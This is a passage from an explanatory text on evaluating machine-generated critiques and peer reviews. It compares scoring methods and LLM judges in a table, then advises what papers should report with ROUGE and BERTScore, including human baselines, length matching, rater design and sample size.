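| MetaCritique, recall | yes | none |
| Weighted points | yes | none |
| ITF-IDF | no | usually raises it, but so does an invented point |
| Retrieval test | yes | may move the review away from its reference |
| LLM judge with a reference | yes | depends on the judge and its instructions |
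| LLM judge without a reference | no | raises it if the judge recognises the point |
| Finding known faults | no, but needs a list of faults | none |
| Quality of the revision | no | raises it if the reviser can use the point |

For a peer review, it would be sensible to check each point against the paper, whether or not a human reviewer made it, and to report coverage of the human reviews separately. Low coverage would then be a reason to look for missed problems, but it wouldn't cancel out evidence that the review's own points were correct. Checking whether each point is true is the hard part. MetaCritique had a correct answer to compare with, but checking a claim that a paper overlooks earlier work may require a literature search.

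### What should a paper report alongside ROUGE or BERTScore?

A paper that reports ROUGE or BERTScore should state the exact settings. For ROUGE, these are the variant, whether the figure is recall or F1, the package and version, whether stemming was used, how sentences were split, and how multiple references were handled. For BERTScore, the original program prints a code that covers most of the settings. The paper should also give the share of texts that exceeded the length limit of the model BERTScore uses.

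An evaluation of critiques should include a human agreement baseline, calculated with the same number of references for people and machines. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a ROUGE-L of 0.14 is poor or about what two people's critiques usually score against each other.

The mismatched-reference test should use the same scoring rule and the same number of references for the right work and the wrong one. The average fall in score and the share of critiques that score higher against the right references are both useful.

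Critiques should be matched in length as closely as possible, preferably by giving every system the same word limit. If they can't be, the paper should report each system's average length and how well always picking the longer critique matches human preferences.

Direct ratings matter most. Raters should know the subject, see the work itself and not know which system wrote which critique. Wu and colleagues note that people are often more consistent when they choose between two reviews than when they score each one. But the experienced reviewers in Chang and colleagues' study gave the same verdict on only 75% of pairs, so each pair needs at least two raters. Small studies can also miss real differences. If people prefer one system's critiques 60% of the time, a study needs about 200 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the usual 5% significance level.

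Researchers who have human ratings for individual critiques can also calculate how well ROUGE and BERTScore agree with those ratings on their own data. If the agreement is high, the scores could reasonably replace human ratings in later experiments with similar systems and critiques of similar length.

ROUGE and BERTScore can be useful even where they don't measure quality. They are fast to compute and give the same result every time if the scoring software doesn't change, so a sudden drop after an update to the system being tested probably means that something has broken. ROUGE-2 can find critiques of different works that share whole phrases, which often means that a system is filling in a template. BERTScore can help catch a review attached to the wrong paper. ROUGE is also reasonable for parts of a critique where the wording can't vary much, such as the names and numbers in a reviewer's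 summary of the work.
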